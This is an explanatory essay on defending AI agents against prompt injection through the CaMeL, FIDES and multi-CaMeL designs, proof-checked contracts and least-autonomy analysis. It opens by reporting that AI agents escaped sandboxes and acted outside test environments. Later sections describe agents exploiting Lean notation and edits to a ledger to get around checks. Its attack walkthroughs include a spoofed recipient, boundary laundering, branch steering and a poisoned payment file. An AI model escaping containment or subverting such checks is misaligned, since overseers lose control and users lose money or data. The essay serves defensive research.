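The agent itself, as well as an attacker, may find a gap. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 that their agents had acted outside their test environments.

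Strong isolation can also make such behaviour harder to spot. Companies often install security software that monitors the programs on each employee's computer, but it can't monitor what runs inside Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Administrators can export event logs from Cowork afterwards, but Anthropic concedes that this is not the same as live monitoring.

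## CaMeL: harm through tools the task needs

The shop's manager asks an assistant to send the supply contract to Dana, who works for a supplier, at the email address she gave in her last message. An attacker has also written to the manager, signing as Dana and giving a different address. The assistant reads both emails, attaches the right file and sends it to the attacker.

Removing tools can't prevent this, because the task needs every tool the assistant used. RiskGate's software would show `send_email` at the right step, aiAuthZ would find the manager's signature on the request, and a sandbox would let the message through to an approved mail server. Only the recipient is wrong, and the attacker's address looks as plausible as Dana's. A fixed list of approved recipients would block the attacker's address, but it would also block the first message to anyone new, as the list of payees did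 in the aiAuthZ test.

CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, tracks where the address came from. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced this Google DeepMind design in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). Its "capabilities" are labels attached to pieces of data, which differs from Hardy's use of the word.

### A planner that never reads the mail

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how CaMeL divides the work:

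- The *planner* is a language model that receives the user's request and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. It never sees the emails.
- The *reader* is a second language model that processes untrusted text and has no tools. The program uses it like a function, for example to find an address in an email.
- The *interpreter* is ordinary software that runs the program, stores each value and calls the tools. It labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it.

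Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a Python function written in advance. The policy receives the tool's name, the arguments and their labels, and returns either permission or a refusal with a reason.

In 2023, Simon Willison proposed separating the planner from the reader, which he called the Dual LLM pattern. This separation protects the program's *control flow*, meaning which tools run and in what order. If an email contains an instruction to forward the whole mailbox, the instruction may affect the reader's output, but the reader can't call tools, and the planner has already finished the program. The email can at most influence which of the program's existing branches runs.

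The separation does not protect the *data flow*, the values that pass from one step to the next. Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt (2025), in *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents*, give the example of an agent that plans to find a company report on the web, summarize it and email the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't add a step, but can put a phishing message into the email. CaMeL's labels and policies are meant to handle such cases.

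The interpreter is the gate in the path condition. Neither model can call a tool directly, so every path to `send_email` goes through the interpreter, as long as the restricted Python has no other way to reach the network and nobody has connected the tool elsewhere.

### The contract email, line by line

For the manager's request, the planner might write this program:

```
messages = search_emails("Dana")
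address = ask_reader("Which address does Dana give?", messages)
contract = get_file("supply-contract.pdf")
send_email(to=address, text="Here is the contract.", file=contract)
```

Suppose the manager has already shared the contract with Dana's real address, `dana@supplier.example`, in the shop's file store. Suppose also that the policy for `send_email` has one rule, that every recipient must be a permitted reader of everything in the message. The interpreter would then record these labels:

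| Line | Value | Source | Permitted readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `messages` | One email from Dana and one from the attacker | The manager |
| 2 | `address` | The same two emails, through the reader | The manager |
| 3 | `contract` | The shop's file store | The manager and `dana@supplier.example` |
| 4 | The text of the message | The planner, working from the manager's request | Anyone |

The first row combines two labels. The manager and Dana may read Dana's email, while the manager and the attacker may read the attacker's, so only the manager may read both. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give the general rule for a value made from *x* and *y*:

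readers(*x*, *y*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

writers(*x*, *y*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)

As the program combines data, the set of people allowed to read a value can only shrink, and the set of people who could have influenced it can only grow.

By line 4, the reader has returned the attacker's address. That address isn't among the contract's permitted readers, so the interpreter blocks the call. If the attacker had never written, the planner would have produced the same four lines, the reader would have returned `dana@supplier.example`, and the interpreter would have sent the email.

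This rule limits where the file can go, regardless of who chose the address. Costa and colleagues also describe a rule that requires the recipient's address, but not the text of the message, to come from a trusted source. That rule would also stop the attack, but it would block the legitimate email too, because Dana's address also came from an email. The manager would have to type the address herself.

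### The price of the policy checks

In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) reran CaMeL on the banking part of AgentDojo, which has 144 pairs of a user's task and an attacker's goal. In 97 of them, the attacker needs a tool or file that a program for the user's task would never include, so fixing the program in advance should be enough to stop the attack. In the other 47, about a third, the program already contains the calls the attacker needs. Some attacks succeeded with CaMeL's policies switched off. Switching them on blocked every attack but cut the number of user tasks CaMeL completed by about half.

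*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival system, reran CaMeL on all of AgentDojo. It reports that none of the 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks, while SecureClaw and Progent each completed 59. A competitor ran this comparison and had to adapt CaMeL's published code, which may have lowered CaMeL's score. Still, as in the banking result, CaMeL stopped the benchmark's attacks but left many tasks unfinished.

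With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent on the median task, according to *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025).

The most recent evaluation suggests that CaMeL reduces task completion less for stronger models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment in which one agent delegates work to four others. Running each agent under CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The researchers ran CaMeL without any policies, so these figures measure only the effect of planning without seeing tool outputs. Enforcing policies as well would probably lower completion further.

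Developers can avoid some of CaMeL's disadvantages by specifying the form of each tool's results in its description, which they have to do only once per tool. An ordinary agent can look at a result and work out how it is organized, but CaMeL's planner has to write code that handles the result before it exists. The default tool descriptions in AgentDojo and AssetOpsBench don't specify the form of the results, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added this information.

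### Tasks that nobody can plan blind

Better descriptions don't help when the right action depends on what the data says. Costa and colleagues define this dependence precisely. For a given task, let *S*(*d*) be the set of action sequences, each ending in an answer to the user, that would solve the task if the stored data were *d*. The task is *data independent* if at least one sequence works for all the data the agent might find:

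⋂ *S*(*d*) ≠ ∅, taken over every possible *d*

Sending a colleague the three latest emails is data independent, because the program can forward them without reading their contents. "Complete the tasks due today in my to-do app" is data dependent, because the planner can't choose which tools to call until it has read the list.

A program can include branches for cases the planner foresees, such as one action for a customer who has paid and another for a customer who hasn't. But Peters-Gill and colleagues found that most of the unfinished tasks failed because the planner had committed to a program before seeing any data. Sometimes the need for another action became clear only after a tool had returned its result. In some AssetOpsBench runs, an agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for a similar machine or period instead. The calling program, written beforehand,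 used that data as if it were the data requested.

A planner can get around this restriction by writing a program that lets untrusted text choose the tools. One banking task in AgentDojo asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two of the runs without policies, Garby and colleagues found that the planner had written a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's text could choose any of them. An attacker who controlled the file then had much the same power as over an agent without CaMeL, even though the program was fixed in advance and the interpreter ran it faithfully. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked these attacks as well.

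FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, gives its planner more information than CaMeL does. The planner works one step at a time and can see a tool's result if the result is at least as trustworthy as what it has already read and no more confidential. The software stores other results as named variables, which the planner can pass to tools without seeing what they contain. The planner can also ask an isolated model a question about a variable and restrict the answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. A policy can then let the planner act on a yes-or-no answer, because an attacker who controls the text can influence only one bit. That bit can still be enough to cause harm. If the question is whether an invoice is genuine, for example, the attacker could make the model answer yes for a fraudulent one.

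With suitable policies enforced, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo and, using OpenAI's o1 model, completed 16 percent more tasks on average than a basic planner. Costa and colleagues also report that every planner they tested, including FIDES, allowed practical attacks when it ran without policy checks.

### Programs for a computer screen

Some agents work by looking at a screen and clicking rather than calling a tool such as `send_email`, so they normally choose each action after seeing the result of the previous one. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) nevertheless got CaMeL to operate a computer. The planner writes a program that repeatedly queries a second model about what is on the screen, checks the answer against the planner's predictions and then picks a branch. The planner has to account for pop-ups, missing buttons and half-loaded pages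 in advance. Its programs averaged 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and five calls for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo.

Foerster and colleagues report that this design keeps up to 57 percent of a frontier model's performance on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. They tested it on 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the model completed 62 of them at least once in five attempts, but only 31 (28 percent) on a single attempt. The lower figure is more relevant to everyday use, because a user who wants to buy one train ticket can't let the agent try five times and keep the best result. Still, these results are notable for an agent whose planner never sees the screen. The CaMeL agent used about 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. A version based on FIDES used 29.6 times as many because it called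 the planner again at every step.

An attacker who controls part of a web page can't add a click that isn't in the program. But the attacker may be able to make the second model misreport the screen, so that the program takes a branch meant for another situation. Foerster and colleagues call this *branch steering*. They tried comparing the screen with the page's underlying code and asking another model for a second opinion, but found attacks that defeated both checks.

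Policies offer little help when a tool's effect is unclear. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that CaMeL and FIDES both assume tools with a clear meaning. A policy can allow or block emailing a contract to a certain address, but a click at a given position might close a window or transfer money. This is another reason to prefer narrow tools such as `issue_refund`, because their argument names show what the values are for.

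### When the policy has to ask

Someone has to write a policy for each tool with consequential effects, and the labels the policy relies on have to be correct. The contract rule worked because the manager had already shared the file with Dana. If the manager hadn't, the interpreter would have refused to send it to Dana as well as to the attacker. The interpreter would have sent the file to the attacker if everyone had permission to read it.

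The software could ask the manager what to do instead of refusing. Costa and colleagues warn that such prompts can lead to fatigue, and an attacker who has already imitated Dana in an email may fool the manager as well. The labels could at least make the prompt more useful than a bare request for permission to send mail, by showing the address and the sender of the email it came from. The manager would then have a reason to check more carefully.

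Garby and colleagues built an agent called Randori that lets the planner make exceptions explicitly. An instruction named `endorse` marks an untrusted value as acceptable for a particular use, and a reviewer can find every `endorse` in the program. The planner writes these exceptions before any untrusted text arrives, so an attacker can't ask for one, although a careless planner can still grant too many. Randori completed about as many of the banking tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs. On this benchmark, the exceptions recovered much of the lost usefulness with a small loss of protection.

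Both successful attacks targeted the same task, in which the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. The agent ran the intended program, called the permitted payment tool and paid the wrong person. Without the exception, Randori blocked the payment, but it would also have blocked a genuine bill payment.

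The same case appeared in CaMeL's original evaluation. Garby and colleagues recount that the benchmark counted two injections as successful there, this one and a false alarm in which the agent quoted hotel reviews and the benchmark mistook the quotation for an attack. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues considered the payment case outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. Labels can show that a payment request came from a file that outsiders can edit, but not whether the request is honest. Similarly, if an attacker's email falsely claims that a delivery has arrived, the assistant can include the claim in a summary for the manager without breaking any rule.

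### Permitted calls that add up to harm

A gate that considers one call at a time can approve every step of a harmful sequence. Suppose an injected instruction leads an agent without CaMeL to look up a customer's home address, rewrite it as a short note and send the note through a courier's enquiry form. The shop allows the agent to look up addresses and contact couriers. For the last call, the gate receives the tool's name, the recipient and some text. If the agent has reworded or encoded the address, the text may contain nothing the gate would recognize as customer data.

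A record of data flow supplies the missing history. The address has a label that limits who may read it, and the software gives the note the same restriction because it made the note from the address. The policy for the courier tool can then refuse the note without recognizing its words. Because of the label, a gate can check a single argument when the call arrives instead of examining the whole sequence.

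Surapani and colleagues describe this as combining two graphs. The first, which aiAuthZ checks, records who holds authority and who passed it on. The second, which CaMeL's labels provide, records where information came from and where it can go.

Labels don't help if no data passes between the harmful calls. To catch the eight 50-pound refunds, for example, the gate needs a running total. Costa and colleagues note that software like theirs could keep a history of the agent's actions and apply rules to all of it, although the policies in their paper check only the latest action.

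Other rules concern order. Nikolaou and colleagues give the example of an agent that helps a security team and must have approval before it disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL would test the policy only when the program reached that call, perhaps after a long and expensive investigation. CaMeLoT, their extension of CaMeL, checks the program before any tool runs:

1. It converts the program into a *finite-state machine*, a map of every point the program can reach and every step it can take from there.
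2. It marks each point with the tools that have already run and the sources of the values in use.
3. A *model checker*, a program that examines all the paths through such a map, looks for a path that breaks a rule.
4. If it finds one, CaMeLoT describes the path to the planner, which rewrites the program, for example by adding the approval step.
5. If it finds none, the program runs under CaMeL's usual checks.

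The rules use temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. For instance, A[¬`isolate_host` U `confirm_host`] means that on every path the agent does not disconnect a computer until it has confirmed which one. Temporal logic can also require that something eventually happens, for example that the agent resolves or escalates every incident before it finishes. A gate at the tool call can't enforce that kind of rule, because it has nothing to refuse when the agent never makes the call.

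Checking in advance has limits too. CaMeLoT assumes that a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject a safe program. It also can't check values that appear only when the program runs. If a program refunds every customer who has complained, nobody can add up the refunds before reading the complaints, so the shop would still need a gate that keeps count.

### Labels lost between agents

Labels protect data only as long as the software keeps them attached to it. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that an attack can succeed when one CaMeL agent calls another. They asked a coordinating agent to send Julie a Slack message summarizing all job applicants. The agent got the data from a database agent, summarized it and asked a notification agent to deliver the summary. All three agents used CaMeL. An entry in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

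The first two agents ran the same programs as they would have without the attack. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. The planner therefore wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this *boundary laundering*, because text that one agent treated as untrusted was treated as trusted by the next. They also prove that if agents can pass on what their tools return, any hierarchy of two or more agents with at least one source of untrusted data has some user request that exposes it to this failure, even if each agent is secure on its own.

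Their repair, multi-CaMeL, gives each request two parts. One is an instruction, which the receiving planner reads. The other is a set of named values, which the receiving program can use but the planner never sees. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, and the labels travel with the values. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of AgentDojo that divides the tools among several agents, with 949 attacked tasks for each model and design:

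| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that succeeded against separate CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. On AssetOpsBench, the repair lowered the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest models. The repair's guarantee requires the interpreter to detect every dependence on a tool's output, but Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter, which multi-CaMeL extends, can miss some indirect ones.

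CaMeL may still be worth using with GPT-5.5, even though the model resisted all the attacks on its own. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against treating this result as immunity, because attackers who adapted their attempts in a large red-teaming exercise had some success against every frontier model tested. The benchmark's injections are also mostly attempts to trigger an additional action, which a fixed program rules out. They are a poor test of the attack on the manager's email, in which the program is correct but the address is false. Since these trials used no policies, multi-CaMeL would have passed the attacker's address through the data channel and sent the contract to it.

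## Proof-Carrying Contracts: what must hold before a gate can be proved safe

Even if a gate survives many attacks in testing, the next model or attacker may try something the tests left out. A mathematical proof can cover every request an agent might make, as long as the proof's assumptions are true of the real system. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) gives such a proof for a design in which the agent must justify each tool call before the call runs.

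### A family, a travel agency and 2,000 euros

In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The family can't inspect the agent, which may favour hotels that pay the agency a commission. The two sides therefore sign a contract precise enough for a computer to check. It has three main parts:

- The *clauses* must hold at every moment. The agent may commit at most 2,000 euros, including fees. It may send the passport only to the consulate, and may book only hotels rated at least 7 out of 10.
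- The *goal* is a confirmed booking for each night and a granted visa.
- The *endings* settle the agency's fee of 300 euros. The agency receives it once the agent proves that it has reached the goal. The family gets it back if the consulate refuses the visa or 30 days pass.

The gate is a program called the Airlock, which holds the fee and the passport. The agent runs inside it and can act only through the contract's tools. With each call, the agent must supply a proof that the clauses will hold throughout the call, whatever the outside services return. The proof is an argument written in Lean, a formal language, so that a small program can check every step. The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, checks the agent's proof, and runs the call only if the proof is correct. Otherwise the agent gets an error message and can try again. Checking a proof is usually quick, even though finding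 one may take a long search.

In a sample session, the agent first tries to book the Belvedere, an unrated hotel that pays the agency a commission. It can't prove that this booking satisfies the rating clause, so the Airlock refuses. The agent asks for a rating and gets a 5, and asking again returns the same recorded 5. It then books the Aurora, rated 8, for 900 euros. Later, it tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to a stranger's address, and the Airlock refuses that call too. The Airlock doesn't have to recognize the conflict of interest or the prompt injection, because each call would break a clause.

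The main theorem is that if the system meets seven assumptions, the clauses hold in the real world from when the contract starts until it closes. This is true for every agent and every sequence of calls and proofs.

### What the agent has to prove

Let *s* be the system's current state, including the bookings and the money committed, and let *C*(*s*) mean that *s* satisfies the clauses. Each tool has a *transition model* *D*, a description of what can happen while the tool runs. *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) means that a call with input *i*, starting from state *s*, might pass through state *s*′. To make the call, the agent must prove two statements:

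∃*s*′ *D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′)

∀*s*′ (*D*(*i*, *s*, *s*′) ⇒ *C*(*s*′))

The first statement means the tool's description covers the call. The second means every state the call might pass through satisfies the clauses. Without the first, a call that the description left out would satisfy the second automatically, and the Airlock would approve a call whose effects nobody had described.

The agent may not see the whole state, so it must prove both statements for every *s* that satisfies the clauses and matches what it can see. The state can also change while the agent looks for a proof. Each request therefore specifies how many of the Airlock's own maintenance steps may pass before the call runs, and the proof must allow for any changes during those steps.

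For a payment, the proof can be very short. If the agent has already committed *b* euros from a budget of *B*, it can pay up to *q* more as long as *b* + *q* ≤ *B*.

This approach allows more than many fixed rules. A limit of 600 euros a night would keep the trip within 2,000 euros, but it would refuse one night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, which cost only 1,900. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that any safe rule using the same tool descriptions and view of the state can allow only calls that meet the proof requirement. For a budget this simple, though, an ordinary gate with a running total would work just as well. Proofs become more useful when nobody can write a simple rule that allows every safe action.

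### Why the proof needs isolation

All of this relies on *D* describing everything that can happen while a tool runs, including any actions the agent can take outside the Airlock.

Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of an agent that deletes or sends messages in a mailbox while an approved tool is reading it. Suppose the tool's description allows new mail to arrive but assumes that unprocessed messages stay in the mailbox. The agent supplies a correct proof, and the Airlock starts the tool. While the tool is running, the agent uses a shell outside the Airlock to delete a message from the consulate. The tool finds the mailbox empty, and the Airlock wrongly concludes that no message is waiting. The proof was valid, but it assumed that only the tool and the mail service could change the mailbox.

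The developer could widen the description so that any message may vanish at any time. An empty mailbox would then no longer prove that the agent had read all the mail, so the agent couldn't make any call that depended on having done so. If the wider description included a broken clause during every call, the Airlock would have to refuse every call, and the agent could do no work.

Sometimes a wider description doesn't help. Suppose the agent uses the shell to email a private letter to a stranger. The Airlock's log of sent documents doesn't change, because the letter didn't go through the Airlock. The log still satisfies the clauses, but it no longer includes every document the agent has sent.

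The paper's appendix describes a similar failure with payments. The Airlock keeps a ledger and enters each payment's spending limit before it asks the payment provider to issue the payment. The order matters because the provider may charge the account before its reply arrives. Suppose the ledger has entries of 900, 500 and 500 euros, a total of 1,900, and the agent can edit the file:

1. The agent erases the 900-euro entry, so the ledger's total falls to 1,000.
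2. It requests another payment of 900 euros and correctly proves that 1,000 + 900 ≤ 2,000.
3. The Airlock accepts the proof and makes the payment.
4. The family has now committed 2,800 euros, although the ledger shows 1,900.

The checker and the payment tool both worked correctly in this example. An agent that held the payment key could do the same damage by paying the merchant directly, without touching the ledger.

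The theorem therefore assumes isolation, meaning that the agent can change the outside world, the Airlock's records or a running tool only through calls the Airlock has approved. A tool may receive only the input fixed at the start of its call. Isolation is stricter than the path condition because it also rules out the agent changing a file while an approved tool is reading it.

Ciliberto and colleagues recommend a container or a small virtual machine for this. It should have no network connection, except to the model's provider if the contract permits one, and no access to the Airlock's files, memory or credentials. The aiAuthZ test with the built-in tools left on would fail this requirement, as would a coding agent whose shell could reach the payment ledger.

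Isolation is sufficient for the proof but not necessary. The clauses would still hold if an agent kept direct access to a service, as long as the tool descriptions covered everything it might do there.

### A guarantee that doesn't depend on the model

To extend the guarantee to every agent, Ciliberto and colleagues compare a tool call made while the agent is running with the same call made while all the agent's processes are stopped. Under isolation, anything that can happen during the call with the agent running can also happen with it stopped. A developer can therefore check the tools once, with no agent present, and the result applies to any agent connected later. The "agent" includes the model, the software that runs it and every process they start, including scripts launched from a shell.

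The proof needs no claim about whether the model is honest or has resisted an injected instruction. It makes these assumptions instead:

| Assumption | What it requires | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | A bug lets a false proof through |
| Coverage | Each tool's description includes every state the tool can pass through | The description omits a booking fee |
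| Control | The Airlock starts the contract with the clauses satisfied and keeps them satisfied between calls | It waits too long to stop a running cost |
| Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call it checked | The recipient changes after the check |
| Fidelity | The records stay true of the outside world | A hotel cancels a room that the records list as held |
| Adequacy | Records that satisfy the clauses guarantee the intended protection | The clauses limit hotel prices but omit fees |
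| Isolation | The agent acts only through approved calls | The agent's shell can use the payment key |

Control matters because the world keeps changing while the agent is thinking. Suppose an agent runs cloud computing jobs on a budget of 100 euros. The jobs cost up to 2 euros a minute and take up to 5 minutes to stop, so the Airlock must always keep 10 euros in reserve. If it checks the jobs every 10 minutes, they can cost another 20 euros between checks, so it can safely wait for the next check only if the bill is 70 euros or less.

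Fidelity depends partly on outside companies. In the payment example, the records are accurate if every payment satisfies

amount charged ≤ limit issued by the provider ≤ limit in the ledger

Adding up all the payments then shows that the total charged can't exceed the ledger's total, which the clause keeps within the budget. The Airlock can ensure the second inequality by controlling the ledger and the payment key, but only the provider can ensure the first. If the provider lets merchants charge slightly more than the limit, the ledger has to include that margin.

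### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Even a perfectly isolated gate cannot enforce some rules. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before it breaks a rule. He proved that such monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which are rules where any violation occurs at a definite step and no later step can repair it. Basin et al. (2012) summarize the result as two requirements: the sequence of actions must be enough to show whether a run complies, and nothing bad may happen at any point in a compliant run.

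The rule "send no messages after reading a file" qualifies. The monitor only has to record whether the program has read a file. After a read, the monitor stops the program at its first attempt to send a message.

A rule that nobody may be denied a service forever is not a safety property. In the shop, such a rule might say that every customer with a valid claim eventually gets a refund. However long a customer has waited, the agent might still pay tomorrow, so the monitor never reaches a step at which the agent has definitely broken the rule. A 14-day limit would make it a safety property, but the monitor still couldn't enforce it, because stopping the agent on the fourteenth day wouldn't pay the customer. Schneider notes that monitors of this kind can't enforce every safety property.

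The Airlock can do more than these monitors can because it has descriptions of the tools and can act on its own. If a contract has a deadline, the Airlock can start refunding the family's fee in time to meet it, even if the agent has stopped working. But neither the deadline nor the proofs can make the agent finish booking the trip.

Rules about leaking information are also difficult. Whether a message reveals a secret depends partly on what the program would have sent if the secret had been different, but a monitor observes only one run. Schneider points out that monitors meant to prevent leaks enforce a stricter rule, which may also block harmless runs. CaMeL's labels can likewise block a message that reveals nothing private.

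### Safe permissions that are dangerous together

The theorem covers one agent under one contract, and Ciliberto and colleagues leave agents that share resources to a second paper. If a company runs several agents, permissions that are harmless in each one may be dangerous in combination. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes a way to find such combinations before the agents run.

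He arranges the company's resources in a tree of divisions, departments and teams, and measures how far apart two actions are:

*d*(*a*, *b*) = *F* × 2^−(2*k* + 1)

Here *k* is the depth in the tree of the smallest unit that contains both resources, with the whole company at depth 0. *F* is between 1 and 2 and is higher for more sensitive resources. Actions in the same team are therefore close together, while actions in different divisions are far apart. Two actions on the same resource have a distance of 0.

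He then draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first can write to a resource that the second reads, or if the two can communicate directly. The arrow counts only if the actions involved are at least a chosen distance θ apart. An agent's *effective autonomy*, *E*(*U*), consists of its own permitted actions and those of every agent it can reach by following arrows. A system has *least autonomy* if it meets three conditions:

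1. For every agent *U* and all different actions *a* and *b* in *E*(*U*), *d*(*a*, *b*) ≤ τ, where τ is a limit set by the company.
2. The company has explicitly allowed every arrow.
3. No two agents form a dangerous combination.

Two agents form a dangerous combination if one can authorize access that the other uses and a path of arrows connects them in either direction. They are also a dangerous combination if one can influence the other and they can reach two areas that the company's policy keeps separate.

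In Parisel's example, a finance agent can write wire transfers and add entries to a queue of signing authorizations. An engineering agent can read that queue and the manifest for a software release. The smallest unit containing both the wire transfers and the manifest is at depth 1, and *F* is 1.75, so the distance is 1.75 × 2^−3, or 0.21875. This is below the limit τ = 0.5, so both agents pass the first condition. The company has also allowed the arrow between them. But an entry in the queue can authorize access to the manifest, so the pair fails the third condition. Someone who reviewed each agent's permissions separately could easily miss this.

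The test may also flag many ordinary approval systems. An approver has to send its decision to whoever asked for it, and usually needs evidence from them first. If these exchanges cross departments, the test may treat them as dangerous combinations. Parisel presents a positive result as a reason for review, since it doesn't prove that the agents could carry out an attack.

The distance also doesn't depend on what an action does. Reading a database and deleting it have a distance of 0 because both use the same resource, so the first condition wouldn't flag an agent that could do both. Parisel acknowledges this and leaves a measure of severity for later work. His only test uses the example's invented company, which has ten agents, so we don't know how many useful warnings or false alarms a real company would get.

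### Wrong contracts and missing tests

A proof can't correct a contract that specifies the wrong thing. Ciliberto and colleagues describe a travel contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates and destinations to match. An agent could satisfy every clause, prove that it had reached the goal and collect the fee for a useless trip. They suggest that another AI system could draft the clauses, explain them in plain language and look for absurd results that the clauses allow, but the family would still have to notice any missing requirements.

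Some clauses depend on judgment, such as whether a hotel is good enough. The Airlock can record the agreed model's rating, but it can't verify that the rating is right. A hotel could write its description to get a high rating from that model.

Tools may also fail to match their descriptions. A booking service can send an authentic confirmation for a room that the hotel later gives to someone else. Testing the service or securing a promise of compensation may reduce the risk or the loss, but the proof still depends on the hotel keeping the room. Isolation is also hard to establish, because someone has to find every way out of the sandbox, and the count of these paths on Anima OS had to be corrected.

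The checker must also receive the right statement. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have exploited changes to notation in a system that accepted Lean proofs. If an agent could redefine the symbols in a statement about the budget so that the statement just meant "true", the agent could supply a valid proof that had nothing to do with the budget. The Airlock therefore has to build the statement itself from the agreed definitions.

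Writing all these definitions would take a lot of work, so Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules for common services, each with its tools, descriptions and proofs. A payment module, for example, could serve many contracts with different budgets. A developer would still have to check that the module's assumptions held in the new system and that other tools didn't interfere with it. The agent also has to find its proofs in time, and no general procedure can decide every statement a contract might produce.

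Ciliberto and colleagues wrote the definitions and proofs in Lean 4 and published them with the code, so others can check the mathematics by computer. They report no trial with a working agent, and the proof scripts in the travel session are only sketches. They set out what a trial should measure, including whether contracts capture the intended task, how long proofs take to find and what the whole system costs. They also want completed tasks reported alongside violations and refused calls, so that a system can't score well by refusing everything.
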